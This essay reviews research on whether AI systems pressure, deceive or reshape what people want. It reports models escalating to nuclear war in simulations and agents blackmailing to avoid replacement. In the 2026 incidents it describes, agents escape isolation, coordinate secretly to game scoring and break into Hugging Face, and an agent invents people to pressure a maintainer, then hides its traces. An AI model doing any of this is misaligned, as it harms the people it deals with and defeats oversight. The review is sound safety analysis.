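Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

This escalation seldom made the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using nuclear weapons. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing badly.

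Threats mostly provoked more threats, but this may be only weak evidence for premise 2, that opposing wants cause recurring burdens and risks, because the targets were models that never made even a symbolic concession. Payne suggested that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. People sometimes give in, so threats might work better on them than on GPT-5.2.

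GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when time was short. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. This fits the earlier break-even calculation, which implies that a ruler with little time left should coerce. But Claude Sonnet 4 escalated about as far with or without a deadline, and Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the crises in which they appeared.

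A war game also leaves out most of what would make preference-shaping attractive. The options covered surrender, diplomacy, conventional war and nuclear war, but no leader could spend a generation making the other country's people want what he wanted. No soldier could refuse an order, so the game couldn't test Hume's point about the mamluks. Some of the instructions encouraged boldness, for example by telling the model that its opportunity might not come again. Payne called the scenarios "deliberately artificial".

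Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to a slow strategy by building up trust. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. Payne interpreted this pattern as deliberate. But the method worked by changing what the opponent believed about Claude, and both sides still wanted the same territory.

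### Bargaining over a meeting

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, directly compared honest persuasion, deception and coercion, with AI agents as both influencers and targets. They told the influencing agent which method to use. In one test, two AI assistants negotiated a time for a meeting between their users. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad slot or no meeting.

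When the researchers asked it to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7 per cent of runs. Each of the other methods did much better on that measure, but persuasion and coercion also wrecked many of the talks:

| Method | Won the preferred slot | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |

A rough calculation shows how much the breakdowns matter. Suppose that fair talks always end in an acceptable slot, and ignore bad slots. Each win then adds half a point and each breakdown loses half a point, so deception gains

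0.5 × (0.697 − 0.134) ≈ 0.28

per negotiation, which is about what Smith and colleagues measured. By the same sum, coercion gains only 0.04 and persuasion less than 0.01. The figure for coercion may be somewhat too low, because the researchers stopped those talks after eight turns instead of twelve, which left less time to reach a deal.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why failed threats are wasteful. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. If he refuses and she goes ahead, she is $100 poorer and his business suffers. In the paper's experiments, a model facing a threat could only give in or refuse.

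The scheduling test also allowed compromise, which decided many of the results. Talks broke down mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise slot. The influencing agent held out for its favourite slot and got nothing. Persuasion and coercion therefore did poorly partly because the influencing agent would not compromise, and one that pressed less hard might have done better with either method.

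Deception probably looks more effective here than it would in a longer relationship. The test ended when the agents booked a meeting or failed to, so a lie had to last only a few minutes. If the same assistants had to schedule a meeting every week, the target might discover the lie and stop believing the other agent. Deception also didn't change the target's aim. The target still sought a good slot for its user but was wrong about which one that was. In other tests by Smith and colleagues, AI agents acting as overseers could also be influenced, most by deception and least by coercion.

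Some models wouldn't use the method they were told to use. Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it was told to coerce. All 17 were in the scheduling talks, and in each it threatened a bad review or report.

Models seem less reluctant to persuade, even for bad ends. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a simulated user of 600 positions, from the harmless (cake is better than pie) to the criminal (abducting people for ransom), and had another model judge whether they tried. Many leading models tried even on harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious, did so in about 30 per cent of the most ethically fraught cases. A later version of Gemini 2.5 tried more than 50 percentage points less often on extreme topics than earlier versions did.

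Kowal and colleagues counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the models met no resistance. Their test therefore measures obedience to a harmful request more than a choice of method. The comparison with threats is also loose, because it involves different models and instructions. Still, if safety training blocks threats more firmly than persuasion, it would push a misaligned agent towards persuasion, which would be another case of Carlsmith's nearest unblocked neighbour.

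### Why a short test favours threats

Changing what someone wants takes time, and a test that lasts minutes ends long before an agent could benefit from trying. Suppose one agent would always rather coerce people, and another would patiently change what they want if it had ten years. In the blackmail scenario, where the agent is about to be replaced and has apparently run out of ways to persuade anyone, both might threaten to expose the affair. A 96 per cent blackmail rate is about as likely from either agent, so it shows that a model is capable of coercion but not that it would prefer coercion to changing what people want.

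Low scores are also weak evidence about slow methods. A model that never blackmails anyone may have no goals that people would object to, or it may have such goals and be able to advance them by being pleasant to people. Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, and ran a broader set of automated checks. They acknowledged that Claude might still take harmful action in situations their tests don't cover.

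In another test by Smith and colleagues, two agents worked on AI research and shared a forum, and one secretly aimed to steer the other in an unproductive direction. With persuasion, the share of runs in which the colleague changed course rose by 21 percentage points. Even within a single session, shorter conversations showed much less influence, while extending them past the 16-turn limit added little. This was still persuasion rather than preference-shaping, because the colleague adopted a new plan but its job was still to do good research.

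A longer test would need targets whose wants can change. Researchers could simulate a town for ten years and let an agent choose among threats, wages, arguments and slow influence. But they would have to decide how easily the townspeople's wants change and how soon they change back, and the agent's choice would largely reflect those decisions. A capable agent would probably choose slow influence if the designers made it easy. The test could still show whether an agent notices that slow influence is possible and is willing to use it. Agents had no chance to do so in the tests above.

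## What deployed AI systems have shown

Ordinary use of an AI lasts far longer than any test. People come back for months with their own problems, and how easily they change isn't programmed, as it can be for simulated users. But records of this use are harder to interpret than test results, because nobody knows what the same people would have wanted without the AI.

### A week of conversations with Claude

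Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they called situational disempowerment, in which people end up believing false things, making value judgements that aren't really theirs, or acting against their values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

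They gave the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her without her noticing into the view that economic needs should come before wildlife, or misstate her position in a public comment it writes for her. The second case is the closest to preference-shaping.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone's own values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation gave the AI an opening to distort something. A user who tells Claude "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as a severe case even if Claude's guidance matches what she would have decided anyway.

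A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
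| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | None |

These rates are low but vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40 per cent of all use.

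In one typical group of severe cases, users who suspected that someone was watching them asked whether they were crazy, and Claude confirmed their suspicion. Users usually asked for this kind of confirmation. Claude seldom made up the false belief and mostly strengthened one the user already held, much as the chatbots trained on simulated users did.

The last row of the table provides very little evidence about preference-shaping, because the researchers could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote came back and complained that "it wasn't me". But a person who has come to want something new, and is content with it, has nothing to complain about, so the method would miss contented compliance even if it were common. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged the general problem, and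 compared it to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions.

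Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. People apparently give an AI lower ratings for influence they notice and dislike. As with flattery, training on such ratings could fail to reduce subtler influence.

This is evidence from real users of something the earlier training experiments mostly had to simulate. But few people rate conversations, those who do may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic also doesn't train Claude on raw thumbs-up ratings. When the researchers used one of the company's preference models, which score answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to invented prompts, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell much.

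The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed people's behaviour or different people had started leaving ratings.

All these figures depend on one AI model's judgement of another's conversations. More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test because there are only four levels. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Mistakes also matter more when what is being counted is rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations "severe", those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The first screening also missed slightly more than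 a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the figures.

Some errors were obvious. For example, a category meant for users who treated Claude as their master also included users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues warned that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the standard model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

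*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent said the writer relied on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another complained, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

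Lai found that people demanded rights or a say in the decision in 52 per cent of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15 per cent of other posts. Only 31 posts used such words, so the difference is only suggestive. It fits the experiments in which people held back when someone controlled them, although here the company exercised the control and people resisted it on the AI's behalf.

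In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), based on 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, found that the second protest was larger than the first. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to OpenAI, some business customers kept the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

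Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts by the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a relationship, 31 per cent the way GPT-4o talked, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent (a post could count under two headings). Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2 per cent were mainly about switching to something else.

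*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely successive GPT models respond to users, treats the protest as grief caused by attachment rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. That seems too simple, because many people complained about lost work or having no choice, and a person can be attached to a tool and also be right that the new one is worse.

It is debatable whether GPT-4o changed what these people wanted. They presumably wanted company and help before it existed, and a chatbot that supplies both is closer to satisfying existing preferences than to creating new ones. But people who will accept no replacement want GPT-4o itself, which nobody could have wanted before May 2024. Some people were still posting seven months after it was first removed, while experiments have followed changes in people's values for only two weeks. This is better evidence than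 any experiment has produced that people can develop a new and fairly lasting desire for a particular AI.

It is unclear how many people wanted this. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, and Lai's from 381. OpenAI (2026) said that by January only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate people's attachment, since only paying users could choose it. Even so, the protesters were a very small share of ChatGPT's users.

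### What their attachment achieved

The first protest led OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI also said that users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. So some of what people had liked about GPT-4o carried over to its successors, even though OpenAI retired the model.

At least one OpenAI employee thought users were wrong to defend GPT-4o. Wu quotes a November 2025 post in which the employee, known as roon, called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This would be a safety problem whether or not the model was trying to protect itself, because developers would find it harder to switch off a system with devoted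 users.

It is uncertain how much harder user protests make it to retire a model, since OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite the larger protest. Few people still chose GPT-4o by then, and nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If someone had, its users might have given it up more readily, or they might have refused to believe it.

These studies don't show that GPT-4o sought this loyalty. Lai and Wu read what people posted in public, not what the chatbot had said to them in private. Training on users' approval could explain its warmth without any aim of survival, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. Researchers could test for such an aim by telling one copy of a model that its makers were about to retire it, telling another that they were about to retire a rival model, and comparing how the two copies treated users. If only the first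 became more affectionate or urged people to protest, self-protection would become a more plausible explanation.

### Agents that went around people

In July 2026, AI agents acted against the wishes of the people running them without trying to win anyone's affection. Two such incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Researchers had set the tasks, but nobody had told the agents to target the real organisations and people affected.

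In the first, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

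The agents did not appear to want to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

In the attack itself, the agents did not coerce people or shape their preferences. They could get what they needed from computers, so whether the people at Hugging Face were frightened or content did not matter to the attack. This is a small example of premise 5 failing, and the agents were far from having a decisive advantage.

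METR's account has limits. It mostly covers a single week, and OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential information. METR also had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

### The maintainer who refused

The second incident did involve an agent that needed a person's consent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

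In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. A maintainer had to approve the code, so the agent invented several people and posed as them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. AISI found no evidence that real harm resulted.

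AISI describes pressure but doesn't mention a threat, so in the terms used here this was deceptive persuasion more than coercion. The maintainer presumably wanted to keep the software safe throughout. The agent tried to create a false impression of who supported the change.

As in the staged blackmail tests, the agent had little time for anything slower, since all the unauthorised activity took place within four days. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But AISI reports that the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed to finish properly.

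AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access, so the incident doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would do this for ordinary customers. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, which makes even the rate within the exercise hard to interpret. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. Outsiders can't yet check much of this. AISI declined interviews with Scientific American but plans an independent review with METR.

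### Influence that sets off no alarm

AISI discovered the incident because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. An AI that gradually changed what its users wanted would do so through ordinary conversation, which sets off no such alarm. Its users might be satisfied and give it good ratings. If AI systems attempted 100 break-ins and 100 slow influence campaigns, and investigators caught 50 of the break-ins and 2 of the campaigns, the public record would contain 25 break-ins for every campaign. The incidents of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI systems prefer technical attacks and deception to changing what people want.

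They are not evidence for the opposite view either. A claim that an undetectable campaign is under way deserves little weight until somebody looks for its effects. Sharma and colleagues recommended interviewing users, following them across many conversations and running randomised trials. Researchers could also record what people want before they start using an AI and again a year later, which would at least show whether those wants had moved in a direction that suited the system or its maker.

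A change in what users want would not establish the system's motive. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents. Investigators would examine how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it took active steps to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

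Even a thorough investigation would show only how the agent at AISI behaved with the access and time it had. It invented supporters because it could not approve the code itself. With more access, it might have approved the code and ignored the maintainer, or, given several years, it might have become a trusted contributor whose changes the maintainer was glad to accept. Its behavior over those four days doesn't show which it would have chosen.
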